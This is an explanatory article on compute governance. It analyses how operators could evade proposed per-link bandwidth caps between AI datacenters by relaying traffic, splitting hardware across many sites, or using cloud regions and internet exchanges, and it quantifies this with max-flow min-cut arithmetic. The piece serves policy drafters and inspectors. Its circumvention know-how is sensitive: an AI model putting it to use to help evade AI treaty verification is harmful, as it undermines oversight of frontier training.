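# Relaying traffic between AI datacenters to get around caps on individual links

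## Why an agreement might limit the links between AI datacenters

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips at once, and most proposals to limit AI development by treaty or law would regulate those chips, an approach researchers call compute governance. Chips are a practical target because they are expensive, few companies make them, and a large datacenter draws too much power to hide. A typical rule sets a threshold of computing power for each site. A site is one datacenter or campus with fast internal networking. Sites above the threshold, called covered sites, must register, accept monitoring or stay under a ceiling.

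A cap on each datacenter's computing capacity limits the training of a model only if that training happens at a single site. For years, this was roughly how models were trained. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes the single huge cluster as convenient for regulators, who can detect and measure it. But two sites at the cap have twice the permitted capacity between them, and if they can train one model together, the cap no longer limits what anyone can train.

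Even under the strictest published proposal, a developer could get around the limit on cluster size by linking small clusters. That proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and forbid clusters stronger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside monitored facilities. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training on clusters just small enough to escape that rule. In the simulation, two of them with an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection pass 10²⁴ operations within about two years, using $1.6 million of hardware. The simulator's efficiency estimates come from experiments with smaller models, but those experiments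 included as many as 16 copies training together, so simulating two requires little extrapolation in the number of copies. Laws that count the total operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are, avoid this problem on paper, but a regulator still has to look at sites to check the total.

Companies already link datacenters to get enough power, not to evade limits. Experts expect a frontier training run to need five gigawatts by 2030, and that much power is easier to find in several places than in one, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several datacenters. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, described three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, with a fourth some 50 miles away in Lincoln, and expected the four to form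 one gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. By 2025, Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its datacenters, Patel told Transformer. That year Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive, said the company's AI network could carry up to 400 terabits per second between regions.

Not everyone thinks this calls for new rules. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that the fears are overstated because only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, however they distribute it, and the fibre between their sites takes large construction projects that a government can track. That is a good answer to the worry that governments will no longer know who has the chips, but it helps less with a treaty between rivals. Inspectors under such a treaty may know every site and owner and still need to find out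 whether two sites are training one model.

### What crosses a link

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. To train on many chips, developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. After processing a batch of text, each copy has a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would have improved the copy's predictions. The copies average their gradients and all apply the same average, so they start the next batch identical. This exchange is called synchronization, and the standard operation for it is called all-reduce. As Patel and colleagues explain, every chip waits for the slowest one, and the data moves in giant bursts. A gradient has one number per parameter, so each burst is as large as the model itself.

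Serving users produces almost no traffic by comparison, because questions and answers are sent as text and copies of the model don't exchange data with each other.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compared the bandwidth needed to train and to serve Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 128 chips to each copy of the model. In training, each group of 128 chips must send about 812 gigabytes and receive the same amount every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second each way. Serving users takes the same group about 85 kilobytes per second, some 1.5 million times less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated that the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 needs roughly 100,000 times more bandwidth for training than for serving. They also measured traffic between two machines with two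 chips each, which averaged about 1 gigabyte per second in training and about 10 kilobytes per second in serving. A datacenter has far more than four chips, but even if the estimate were 100 times too high, training would still need about 1,000 times more bandwidth than serving.

Developers can also split a model into successive stages and place the stages at different sites, an approach called pipeline parallelism. The traffic then consists of activations, the intermediate results that one stage passes to the next for every token (a word or piece of a word). For a model with the dimensions Scher and Thiergart give for Llama, a batch of 16 million tokens produces roughly half a terabyte of traffic each way before compression, not much less than the gradients. Each stage needs the previous stage's activations before it can start, so this traffic has to flow at every step.

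An agreement could therefore cap the data rate in each direction on a link, meaning a direct connection between two sites. If the cap is above what serving needs but below what training needs, a single site is again the largest unit that can train a model, as the per-site ceiling assumed. A cap also suits inspectors because they only have to measure how much data passes, so the operator can encrypt everything and need not reveal its code, its data or the model's parameters.

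### Synchronizing less often

The weakness of such a limit is that copies of a model do not have to synchronize at every step. In low-communication training, each site starts from the same model and trains alone on its own data for many steps, perhaps 100 or 500. It then computes how its model has changed. The sites average these changes, add the average to the starting model, and resume training from the result. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts average traffic by a factor of 100.

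Compression cuts the traffic further. A site can send each number with fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and add the rest to its next update. Later versions of DiLoCo synchronize one part of the model at a time while the chips keep computing, so they don't have to wait for the network. However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the averaged model learns somewhat less from the same amount of computing. Kryś and colleagues estimate that traffic falls by a factor of 1,000 or more.

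Scher and Thiergart allowed for this by assuming 100 times fewer exchanges and 100 times less data in each. Multiplying the two reductions, which they noted is imprecise, lowers Llama's 131 gigabytes per second to 13 megabytes per second. They suggested an illustrative cap of 1 megabit per second for each group of 128 chips, to slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold.

Distance between sites matters much less than data rate. Patel and colleagues calculate that a signal needs about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return through fibre. That delay is awkward for chips that exchange data many times a second, but trivial for sites that exchange data every 15 minutes. Rahman found no significant effect of delay on DiLoCo-style training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* treats low bandwidth as a more serious obstacle than unreliable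 machines or a lack of trust between participants. A rule intended to stop sites from working together therefore has to limit the data rate between them.

Link caps mostly fail to constrain reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which a network meter can't distinguish from serving users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether interconnect limits would stop this kind of training. The case for link caps therefore rests on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and it weakens as developers shift computing power to later phases.

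### A running example

Take two large covered sites, A and B, that want to train one model of 1 trillion parameters, with a training step every 10 seconds. The figures are illustrative arithmetic and describe no actual model. If the sites synchronize at every step and send 2 bytes per parameter, each direction of the link must carry

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second.

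If they synchronize every 100 steps and send 1 byte per parameter, the average is

10¹² parameters × 1 byte × 8 bits ÷ 1,000 seconds = 8 gigabits per second.

The second rate is 200 times lower, and it is no floor: Rahman assumes far heavier compression by default.

If the link is capped at 1 gigabit per second, synchronizing at every step would take 16,000 seconds, about four and a half hours, for each 10 seconds of computing. The low-communication recipe needs 8,000 seconds of transfer for each 1,000 seconds of computing, so the pair runs at an eighth of full speed even if transfer and computing overlap perfectly. Together, the two sites then do a quarter of the work that one could do alone. For this recipe, any cap below 4 gigabits per second makes joint training slower than training at one site, assuming the model fits there, so a cap does not have to stop the exchange entirely. Sites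 A and B could respond by synchronizing even less often or compressing more, but this would reduce the quality of the model.

### Proposals in late 2026

The idea began with limits on individual chips. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast connections to each other that nobody can easily network with chips outside the group. Scher and Thiergart proposed applying the limit in networking equipment instead of at the factory, so that operators could retrofit it to chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found bandwidth or latency restrictions in five of them. These include the MIRI draft agreement and the "pause button" from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which lists fixed sets among its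 technical controls.

Most of the designs that give specific limits apply inside a datacenter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest 1 to 10 megabits per second between individual machines, and mention a prototype from the company Amodo that limits each tray of chips. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an unbuilt design, allows 1 gigabit per second for each rack of 72 chips, a thousand times higher than Scher and Thiergart's figure for a larger group. The design can allow this much because a rack is too small to hold a much larger model in training, and because a router would send incoming requests to racks at random. Neither safeguard applies to whole sites, since a large site has room for the entire model and its operator can choose where to send traffic.

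Rahman considers capping the bandwidth of computing sites but thinks caps would probably be ineffective, because a fast connection costs little compared with the chips and there are too many broadband customers to audit. This reasoning makes sense for many small clusters in ordinary buildings, but it is less convincing for a covered site, because inspectors know about the site and can count its fibres.

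No limit of this kind on links between AI datacenters is in force. The closest existing measure is voluntary and has a different purpose. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic has included limits on outgoing bandwidth in its security measures to make it harder to steal a model's parameters. Governments have tried limiting interconnect on chips, with poor results. The United States made interconnect speed a criterion in its 2022 export rules, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults officials for not foreseeing how easily manufacturers could get around it by understating the speed or selling chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later.

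The politics are no further along. President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown in September 2026, and the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be out of reach (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month, large technology firms signed an accord to police themselves, and Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development*). Engineers keep working on ways to verify a limit, as Perrigo described in August (2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*). David (in Somerville), who writes as an interested non-expert, judges that the tools are still not ready to deploy and that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting datacenters down (2026, *Recent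 work on AI workload verification*).

### A cap on what?

An agreement that limits traffic between sites must specify what the limit applies to. The obvious form is a pairwise cap, which limits how many bits per second the link between any two covered sites may carry. A site-total cap would instead limit all traffic entering or leaving a site, whatever its source or destination.

A pairwise cap can restrict joint training without restricting service to customers. Suppose sites A and B have 100,000 chips each, and take Sarbakysh and Moskvin's upper figure for serving users, 10,000 tokens per second per chip at 2 bytes per token. Each site's customers then need up to 16 gigabits per second, twice what the low-communication recipe needs. Customer traffic grows with the number of chips, while the data in each synchronization depends only on the model. A site-total cap high enough for that customer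 traffic would also allow joint training. But hardly any customer traffic has to travel from A to B, so a pairwise cap of 1 gigabit per second would not affect the service and would still let the operator copy a finished model across in a few hours.

But a pairwise cap limits only the direct link between two sites. Each site also connects to cloud regions, internet exchanges, commercial carriers and smaller datacenters, and any of these can relay traffic from one site to the other. If every link along the way respects the cap, how much can the two sites still exchange?

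## Links, paths and cuts: how much two sites can exchange under a pairwise cap

Mathematicians answered the question about sites A and B in the 1950s, while studying rail freight. Ford and Fulkerson, in *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, took up a problem from their colleague T. E. Harris. A rail network connects two cities by way of many others, and each line has a fixed capacity. The problem is to find how much freight can travel from one city to the other if it can use every route at once. The same problem applies to two datacenters that send traffic through relays, with bits per second in place of tons.

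### Paths and cuts

Each link has a capacity in each direction. A path is a series of links that leads from one site to another without visiting any site twice. Traffic can split among several paths, but where two paths share a link, their combined traffic must fit within that link's capacity.

If we divide all the sites and relays into two groups, with A in one and B in the other, the links that lead from A's group to B's group form a cut between A and B. The cut's capacity is the sum of what those links can carry in that direction. Each relay can go in either group, so even a small network with nine relays has 512 cuts.

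Everything A sends to B has to cross every one of these cuts, so the rate can't exceed the capacity of the smallest. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the greatest possible rate from A to B equals that capacity. TU Berlin's *Max-Flow Min-Cut for Single Unicast* calls it remarkable that traffic can always reach this limit, however complicated the network is.

To prove the theorem, we build up the traffic from A to B one path at a time, sending as much as fits along each path that has room on every link. New traffic can push earlier traffic onto a different route if that makes room. Eventually no further path exists, and we mark every site that extra traffic from A could still reach. B is not among them, so the marked and unmarked sites form the two sides of a cut. Every link out of the marked group is full, because otherwise extra traffic could reach another site. Nothing flows back into the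 marked group, because cancelling that flow would also have made room. The total rate from A to B therefore equals the capacity of this cut, and no other arrangement can carry more. Theorem of the Day describes this search and notes that two groups published the theorem independently in 1956. The other group was Elias, Feinstein and Shannon (1956), who worked on communication networks.

Harris was more interested in the cut than in the flow. *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) recounts that Harris and Frank Ross, a retired general, wrote a secret report for the US Air Force in 1955 on how to interrupt Soviet rail traffic. Their model of the rail network had 44 nodes and 105 connections. They found that it could carry 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe and had a bottleneck with exactly that capacity.

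Harris and Ross also criticized the specialists of their day for treating a rail network as a collection of separate through lines. They warned that trains might still get through by other routes even if all those lines were out of action. Relying on a pairwise cap risks the same mistake, because the cap limits each link separately and doesn't account for routes that combine several links.

### What each relay adds

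Suppose a pairwise cap of c applies in each direction. Sites A and B are linked to each other and to each of k relays, and every link runs at the cap. Traffic from A can reach B directly or through any one of the relays. These k + 1 paths share no links, so each can carry c at the same time, for a total of (k + 1)c.

That is also the maximum. Only k + 1 links leave A, so the cut with A alone on one side has a capacity of (k + 1)c. Links between the relays don't help, because all of A's own links are already full. The reachable bandwidth between two sites, meaning the greatest rate at which they can exchange data over all routes together, is therefore

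reachable bandwidth = (k + 1)c.

The same amount can travel from B to A at the same time, since the cap applies to each direction separately.

In the running example, each uncompressed exchange moves 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, each way. Under a cap of 100 gigabits per second, this takes 160 seconds over the direct link. Adding nine relays raises the available bandwidth to 1 terabit per second and cuts the time to 16 seconds. Synchronizing at every 10-second step requires 1.6 terabits per second, which takes 15 relays plus the direct link. No link carries more than 100 gigabits per second in any of these cases, so a meter on any one of them would show the operator complying with the rule.

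A tighter cap requires proportionally more relays. Under a cap of 10 gigabits per second, the same 1.6 terabits per second would take 159 relays. The low-communication recipe needs 8 gigabits per second, which takes only 7 relays under a cap of 1 gigabit per second. By this formula, a pairwise cap does not by itself limit how much two sites can exchange, though an operator may be unable to find or afford enough relays.

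### Long routes and parallel routes

The formula counts routes, not relays. If the nine relays are in a line, so that traffic passes from A through each of them in turn to B, the chain carries only c, and the two sites can exchange 2c including the direct link. If the same nine relays are side by side, each provides a separate route between A and B, and the two sites can exchange 10c including the direct link.

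A longer chain adds delay, but usually not much, because each relay can start forwarding the data before all of it has arrived. If the relays forward it in pieces of 1 gigabyte, each piece takes 0.08 seconds to cross a link at 100 gigabits per second. Nine relays in a row then add about 0.7 seconds, plus the travel time through the fibre, to a transfer of 160 seconds. If each relay stored all 2 terabytes first, the data would take 1,600 seconds to arrive, but an operator has no reason to do this.

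*DualColl* (Ballan and Cohen, 2026) proves the general version of this as an intermediate result. When each machine forwards data as it arrives, the data moves at the rate of the slowest link on its path. Adding another fast link to the path doesn't lower that rate and only causes a short delay at the start.

A limit on the number of hops would do little against relaying, because the useful arrangement has only one relay on each route, which is the shortest detour possible.

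### When many sites train together

So far the relays have only passed data along. But the intermediate sites could also each train their own copy of the model, which weakens a pairwise cap even without any third party.

Suppose n sites take part, and a link capped at c joins every pair of them, an arrangement called a full mesh. Let M be the size of one complete update. The sites divide the model's parameters into n equal shares, and each site takes responsibility for one share. Synchronization then has two steps:

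1. Each site sends every other site the part of its update that falls in that other site's share. Each site adds up what it receives.
2. Each site sends its finished share to all the others, so that everyone ends up with the complete total.

Each step puts M/n on every link in each direction, so the time for both is

synchronization time = 2M/(nc).

For two sites this gives M/c, the same 160 seconds as before, but the time falls as the number of sites grows. If the operator spreads the 200,000 chips at sites A and B over 20 sites of 10,000 each, synchronization takes 16 seconds, the same improvement as adding nine relays. With 32 sites it takes 10 seconds, so the sites can synchronize at every step. Neither arrangement requires more chips, and every link stays within the cap.

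This is because each pair of sites has its own allowance under a pairwise cap, so splitting two sites into 20 raises the number of links from one to 190. If A and B each become ten sites, 100 of those links cross the cut between the two halves of the hardware. Together they can carry 10 terabits per second, up from 100 gigabits between A and B. The theorem still applies, because a network with many senders and many receivers reduces to one with a single sender and a single receiver, as long as any sender may ship to any receiver, as Ford and Fulkerson remark in a footnote.

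Meanwhile, each site has to send 2(n − 1)M/n, which rises only from M for two sites towards 2M for many. Dividing the hardware among more sites therefore at most doubles each site's traffic and spreads it over many more links. A limit on each site's total traffic would not loosen in this way.

### Could the sites do even better?

Patarasuk and Yuan proved in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* that an all-reduce, which adds up one number from each of N machines and gives every machine the result, takes at least 2(N − 1) messages, even if additional machines relay them. For n sites and an update of size M, the total traffic is therefore at least 2(n − 1)M. A full mesh has n(n − 1) one-way links with capacity c each, and dividing the traffic by their combined capacity gives 2M/(nc) again. Without additional relays, no method is therefore faster than the two-step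 method for sites that send ordinary sums. A site could still compress its update to make M smaller.

A cleverer way to encode the data might take less time. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *On the Computation Rate of All-Reduce*, allow any encoding and prove only that the time is at least M/((n − 1)c), a little more than half of what the two-step method needs. They looked for a network in which they could improve either figure and found none. Even the case of three sites is open. This uncertainty is modest for someone choosing a cap, because operators can reach 2M/(nc) today and no future method can make them twice as fast in a full mesh with the same M and c.

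Third-party relays would still help a large group of training sites, especially relays that can do arithmetic. Such a relay can take over a share of the model, add up what all the sites send it, and return the total. Each such relay adds another c, so synchronization takes M divided by (n/2 + k)c. With 20 sites, nine relays cut the time from 16 seconds to 8.4. If the relays can only forward data, the sites can divide the extra capacity evenly among their partners, and synchronization takes about 10.9 seconds.

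### Why a ring gives the wrong impression

An analyst who assumes a different pattern of communication, such as a ring, could easily miss the effect of dividing sites. In a ring, each site sends data only to the next one. The sites again divide the update into n shares. In each round, every site passes one share to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the share on in the next round. After n − 1 rounds each share is complete at one site, and another n − 1 rounds carry the completed shares to every site. Each round moves M/n over each link, so the total time is 2(n − 1)M/(nc), which approaches 2M/c as the ring grows.

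Patarasuk and Yuan proposed this algorithm and showed that no algorithm can beat it if each machine has a single network port. The port is then the bottleneck, and some machine has to send nearly 2M through it whatever the communication pattern. Under a pairwise cap, however, a site can have as many links as it has partners. In a ring of 100 sites, each site uses only two of its 99 possible links.

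The ring also leaves half of each link idle if all the data travels the same way round. Sending half of the data in each direction brings the time down to nearly M/c, as Zhou and Sun's result for rings implies. That is a real gain, but it doesn't grow with the number of sites. The following times are for the 2-terabyte update with a cap of 100 gigabits per second on each pair:

| Training sites | Links in a full mesh | Full mesh | Ring, one direction | Ring, both directions |
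|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 80 seconds | 240 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 20 | 190 | 16 seconds | 304 seconds | 152 seconds |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3.2 seconds | 317 seconds | 158 seconds |

At 100 sites, the synchronization time estimated from a one-way ring is too high by a factor of about 100. A drafter relying on that estimate might consider dividing the hardware among more sites harmless, because the ring gets slightly slower as sites are added.

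These figures leave out the time needed to start each message. In a ring, that time grows with the number of sites, and 100 sites need 198 rounds, while a full mesh always needs two. For updates this large, the overhead is small in both cases. In Patarasuk and Yuan's tests on a cluster of 128 processors, the ring became faster than the usual method once each processor's share exceeded about 2 kilobytes. With 100 sites, each share in the running example is 20 gigabytes.

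### Networks that are neither a ring nor a mesh

Actual sites will have fast links to some partners, slow links to others and none to the rest. Zhao, Maleki and colleagues (2024), in *ForestColl*, worked out how fast the second step of synchronization, in which sites distribute their finished shares, can go on any network. Take any group that leaves out at least one training site. Every training site in the group has to get its share, of size M/n, out to the others. The time is therefore at least

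(M/n) × (number of training sites in the group) ÷ (capacity of the links leaving the group).

The group with the highest result is the bottleneck. Zhao and colleagues showed that some schedule always reaches the bound this group sets, and gave an algorithm that finds such a schedule quickly even for large networks. In networks where links carry data equally well in both directions, the first step takes as long as the second, because it is the second step run backwards.

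In a full mesh, the worst group is all the sites but one. These n − 1 sites must send their shares to the last site over n − 1 links, which takes time M/(nc). Doubling this for the two steps gives the familiar 2M/(nc).

The bound is more useful when a network has a weak point. Suppose the 20 sites are split evenly between two continents, and all traffic between the continents goes through one cable. With a cap of 100 gigabits per second per pair, the 100 pairs that span the ocean could use up to 10 terabits per second. Synchronization still takes 16 seconds if the cable carries only 1 terabit per second each way, because the sites add up their updates within each continent before sending them across and don't need the other 9 terabits per second. The cable slows synchronization only if its capacity falls below 1 terabit per second. At 500 gigabits per second, the time doubles to 32 seconds.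 To slow this group down, an inspector would have to find the cable and limit its total traffic, since the caps on individual pairs have no effect there.

Running the two steps of all-reduce one after the other doesn't always achieve the best possible rate, and Ballan and Cohen give an example of a network where it doesn't. They also give an algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best rate on a network where each connection follows a single path and links are equally fast in both directions. Operators and inspectors could therefore both calculate what a declared set of links allows without guessing the communication pattern.

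Zhao and colleagues also tested their schedules on two machines with 16 Nvidia chips in total. The schedules outperformed Nvidia's own communication library by 27 to 130 percent, depending on the operation. These were short connections inside a datacenter, so the result doesn't predict performance across long-distance relays. It does suggest that an operator would not need to design the routing by hand, because software can already work out how to use an uneven network.

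### Shared fibre, weak relays and common owners

The (k + 1)c result assumes that the routes are separate and that every relay can keep up. Neither has to be true.

Suppose that the direct link and the links to all nine relays leave site A through the same cable. Sharing the cable reduces what A and B can exchange only if it can't carry the combined traffic. If it can carry 1 terabit per second, A and B can still exchange data at that rate. If it can carry only 400 gigabits per second, the cable is the smallest cut, and the 2-terabyte exchange takes 40 seconds no matter how many relays there are. Ballan and Cohen handle such cases by giving each physical link one capacity and counting every connection that runs over the link against it, twice if a route crosses the link twice. The limit also depends on whether the rule caps each pair of sites, which gives the ten routes in the cable ten separate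 allowances, or caps the cable, which gives them one to share.

Results for different pairs of sites also can't be safely added together, because the pairs may share equipment. A and B might reach 1 terabit per second through relays, and so might C and D, but perhaps not at the same time. Ford and Fulkerson warned that their theorem fails when several senders each have their own receiver. In their example, any set of links that separates every sender from its receiver has a total capacity of at least 4, but the network can carry only 3. The theorem is reliable for one pair, or for two groups that pool their traffic, but not for several separate training runs that compete for the same links.

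A relay contributes only what its slower side can carry. If eight relays run at 100 gigabits per second and the ninth can send only 10 gigabits per second to B, the sites can exchange 910 gigabits per second instead of 1,000, and the transfer takes 17.6 seconds instead of 16. If the relay's own equipment is the limit, one can model the relay as two points joined by an internal link of that capacity, and the theorem still applies.

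However, adding up what each relay can carry alone can badly underestimate the total when the relays are linked to each other. Suppose relay 1 can receive 100 gigabits per second from A but send only 10 to B, and relay 2 can receive only 10 from A but send 100 to B. Separately they carry 10 each, or 20 in total. If a link of 100 gigabits per second joins them, relay 1 can pass 90 to relay 2, which sends it on to B, and the pair carries 110. Harris and Ross had this sort of alternative routing in mind. An inspector therefore can't dismiss a relay merely because its link to one of the two sites is slow.

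Two relays that belong to one company contribute 2c if they are in different places and each has its own links to A and B, just as they would under separate owners. Ownership changes the result only if the rule treats the company's sites as a single party, with one allowance of c towards A and another towards B, in which case the two relays together contribute c.

Harris and Ross faced a similar choice about what to count as one point on their map. They first considered using railway junctions, but Ross realized that the railway's administrative divisions would be more manageable, with the total capacity between two neighbouring divisions counted as one link. An inspector can safely group relays by owner in the same way and add up the capacities of their links, because this can overestimate what A and B can exchange but never underestimate it. The choice matters more for whoever drafts the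 rule, because if every registered site counts separately, a company can register one relay building as two sites and double the amount it may pass between A and B.

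## What can serve as a relay, and at what cost

How well a pairwise cap works depends on how many relays an operator can find and afford. To synchronize at every step, the running example needs 15 relays under a cap of 100 gigabits per second and 159 under a cap of 10 gigabits per second. An operator could look for relays among other companies' datacenters, the buildings and exchanges where networks meet, the carriers that make up the public internet, and small sites below the agreement's threshold.

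### Relaying in ordinary networks

Large networks routinely relay traffic. *Cost-effective capacity provisioning in wide area networks with Shoofly* (Singh, Bjørner and colleagues, 2021) measured traffic over the last five months of 2020 on the private network of a large cloud company with datacenters in about 100 regions. On average, more than half of the traffic at a region was only passing through, and in 30 percent of regions the share was over 60 percent. Three quarters of the flows between pairs of regions crossed at least three other regions.

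The company forwarded traffic because linking 100 regions directly to each other would take 4,950 links, and because forwarding lets it send traffic wherever it has room. It was not trying to get around a rule. A complete ban on relaying would therefore prohibit the normal operation of such networks. A company that owns A, B and the network between them may also already have relays.

Each region normally converts the light in a fibre to electrical signals, routes the data, and converts it back to light. To make pass-through traffic cheaper, Singh and colleagues proposed letting some of the light continue straight through, which would save 40 percent of the hardware cost of long-distance capacity. The resulting link looks direct to the routers at both ends, although its fibre runs through other regions. Several such links can share one fibre, so a list of a site's links doesn't show how many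 fibres leave it.

### Cloud regions and other companies' datacenters

A cloud region is a group of datacenters in one area where customers rent machines by the hour. It can serve as a relay if a customer's machines there receive data from A and send it on to B. *Skyplane* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of relaying across 71 regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the three major cloud companies. Those 71 regions would be more than enough to supply 15 relays, but not 159.

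Each rented machine has a speed limit. The machines in that study could each send data to another cloud at up to 5 gigabits per second from AWS, 7 from Google and 16 from Azure. Customers can add machines, up to a quota in each region. At the AWS limit, relaying 1.6 terabits per second takes at least 320 machines, while relaying the 8 gigabits per second that the low-communication recipe needs takes two.

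Customers can also lease a private link. Google's Cross-Cloud Interconnect joins its cloud to another provider's at 10 or 100 gigabits per second and takes a few business days to set up. *Understanding Cross-Cloud Interconnects* (Eliav, Keslassy and colleagues, 2026) found that these links never exceeded their rated capacity, but that the software limits on rented machines were looser and generally took three to five minutes to take effect. In one test, a machine with a nominal limit of 2 gigabits per second sent data at 4.16 for a minute. Synchronization traffic comes in bursts, so a cap that relied on similar software, rather than on the physical speed of a port, could let part of each exchange through at full speed.

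Cloud companies charge an egress fee for each gigabyte that leaves a region, but nothing for data that arrives. Sending data from A through a cloud region to B incurs one egress fee if A is the operator's own building, and two if A is also in a cloud.

### What experiments with relays have found

Jain and colleagues built Skyplane, a free program that finds faster routes than the default one for copying large files between clouds. They measured the speed between every pair of regions, for about $4,000, and collected the price of each route. Skyplane uses this data to find the cheapest set of routes that reaches a chosen speed, or the fastest set within a budget, which is a version of the rail freight problem with prices added. It then rents machines along those routes, cuts the files into chunks and forwards the chunks from machine to machine. The cloud companies don't have to cooperate or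 change anything in their networks.

Their main example is a transfer from Azure's region in central Canada to Google's in Tokyo:

| Route | Speed (gigabits per second) | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.17 | $0.0875 |
| Through Azure's West US 2 region | 12.38 | $0.1075 |
| Through Azure's East Japan region | 13.87 | $0.170 |

Relaying through the western United States doubles the speed of the direct route and raises the price by about a quarter. Relaying through Japan is slightly faster still, but it costs nearly twice as much as the direct route because Azure charges its higher rate to carry the data across the Pacific, plus a second fee when the data leaves Azure.

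Skyplane was up to 4.6 times faster than AWS's own transfer tool and up to 5.0 times faster than Google's, though Azure's tool sometimes matched it. Only part of this speedup came from relays, because Skyplane also used up to eight machines in each region. In a fairer test, Jain and colleagues compared transfers with and without relays, using the same number of machines for both. Relays made transfers between continents 2.08 times faster on average, but transfers within a continent only 1.03 times faster.

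Relays could undermine a cap even within a continent, where they gave only a small gain because the direct route was already fast. A legal cap would make the direct route slow at any distance, so relays between two sites in the same country would then help as much as relays across an ocean.

Skyplane is weaker evidence about scale. The running example's 1.6 terabits per second is about 130 times what the relay between Canada and Tokyo carried in 2023, though the low-communication recipe needs only 8 gigabits per second, which is less than that relay carried. In another test, the benefit of each additional machine shrank well before Jain and colleagues reached 24 machines. They were also working around slow routes and commercial speed limits, which customers are allowed to do, so their results aren't evidence of how cloud companies would behave if relaying broke a law.

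Skyplane sends data to a single destination, but training sites have to send their finished shares to all their partners. *Cloudcast* (Wooders, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended Skyplane to such one-to-many transfers. In its example, sending data from a Google region to six AWS regions separately would cost $720 per terabyte. Sending it once to a cheap AWS region, which then passes it to the others, would cost $240. In a test that copied a 66-billion-parameter language model (122 gigabytes) from one AWS region to five others, Cloudcast was 2.3 times faster than AWS's own replication service and cost 61.5 percent less. Routes with several relays in a row were rarely worth using.

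Planning such routes no longer takes much expertise. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), an AI system spent about an hour and less than $10 searching for a solution to Cloudcast's routing problem. Its best plan cost 31.1 percent less than sending the data to each destination separately, and was close to the best human solution. *SkyHOST* (2026) handles both large files and continuous streams in one system.

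Relays that do part of the arithmetic are also in development. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) proposes a long-distance network that copies and adds up model updates on the way. Each site sends its update once, and the network duplicates it wherever the routes to other sites divide. Near each receiving site, a reprogrammable chip adds up the incoming updates and delivers only the total. Each site sends and receives one update's worth of data however many sites take part, about half as much as in a large full mesh. A cap on a site's total traffic has to account for such networks.

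The two researchers work for the foundation behind DoubleZero, a live network that already supports the copying and is installing the chips. They tested their synchronization schedules in a nine-city simulation and did not train a model. Their method needs a network under common management because the independent carriers of the public internet don't coordinate this kind of copying.

### Colocation sites and internet exchanges

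A colocation site is a building where many companies rent space for their own equipment. Two tenants can connect their machines with a cable, called a cross-connect. Private links between clouds also meet in these buildings. To set up a relay there, an operator only needs a router with one connection towards A and another towards B.

An internet exchange is a shared set of switches through which any member network can send data to any other. If A and B both have ports at an exchange, its switches forward the traffic between them, so the operator needs no relay machines.

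The largest exchanges have room for the running example. DE-CIX, a German operator with exchanges around the world, had 4,300 connected networks and 220 terabits per second of capacity in 2025, according to Compare the Cloud's *DE-CIX crosses 220 terabits as AI infrastructure demand reshapes the internet exchange*. In July 2026, DE-CIX (2026) reported record traffic of 29.5 terabits per second across all its exchanges and 19.6 in Frankfurt alone. Techzine's *Dutch internet exchange sets new record* (2026) reported that traffic at the Amsterdam exchange AMS-IX reached 15 terabits per second in April and that the exchange's number of 400-gigabit ports grew by 65 percent in a year.

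Synchronizing at every step would add a lot of traffic even in Frankfurt. The two directions together come to 3.2 terabits per second, about a sixth of Frankfurt's record, or 3.1 exabytes (billions of gigabytes) over 90 days. Frankfurt carried 48 exabytes in all of 2025, or about 12 per 90 days (DE-CIX, 2026). Smaller exchanges could not carry this much extra traffic without new equipment. DE-CIX's Chicago exchange peaked at 672 gigabits per second in 2025, less than half of what the example needs in one direction. The low-communication recipe's 8 gigabits per second would be about 1 percent of that peak.

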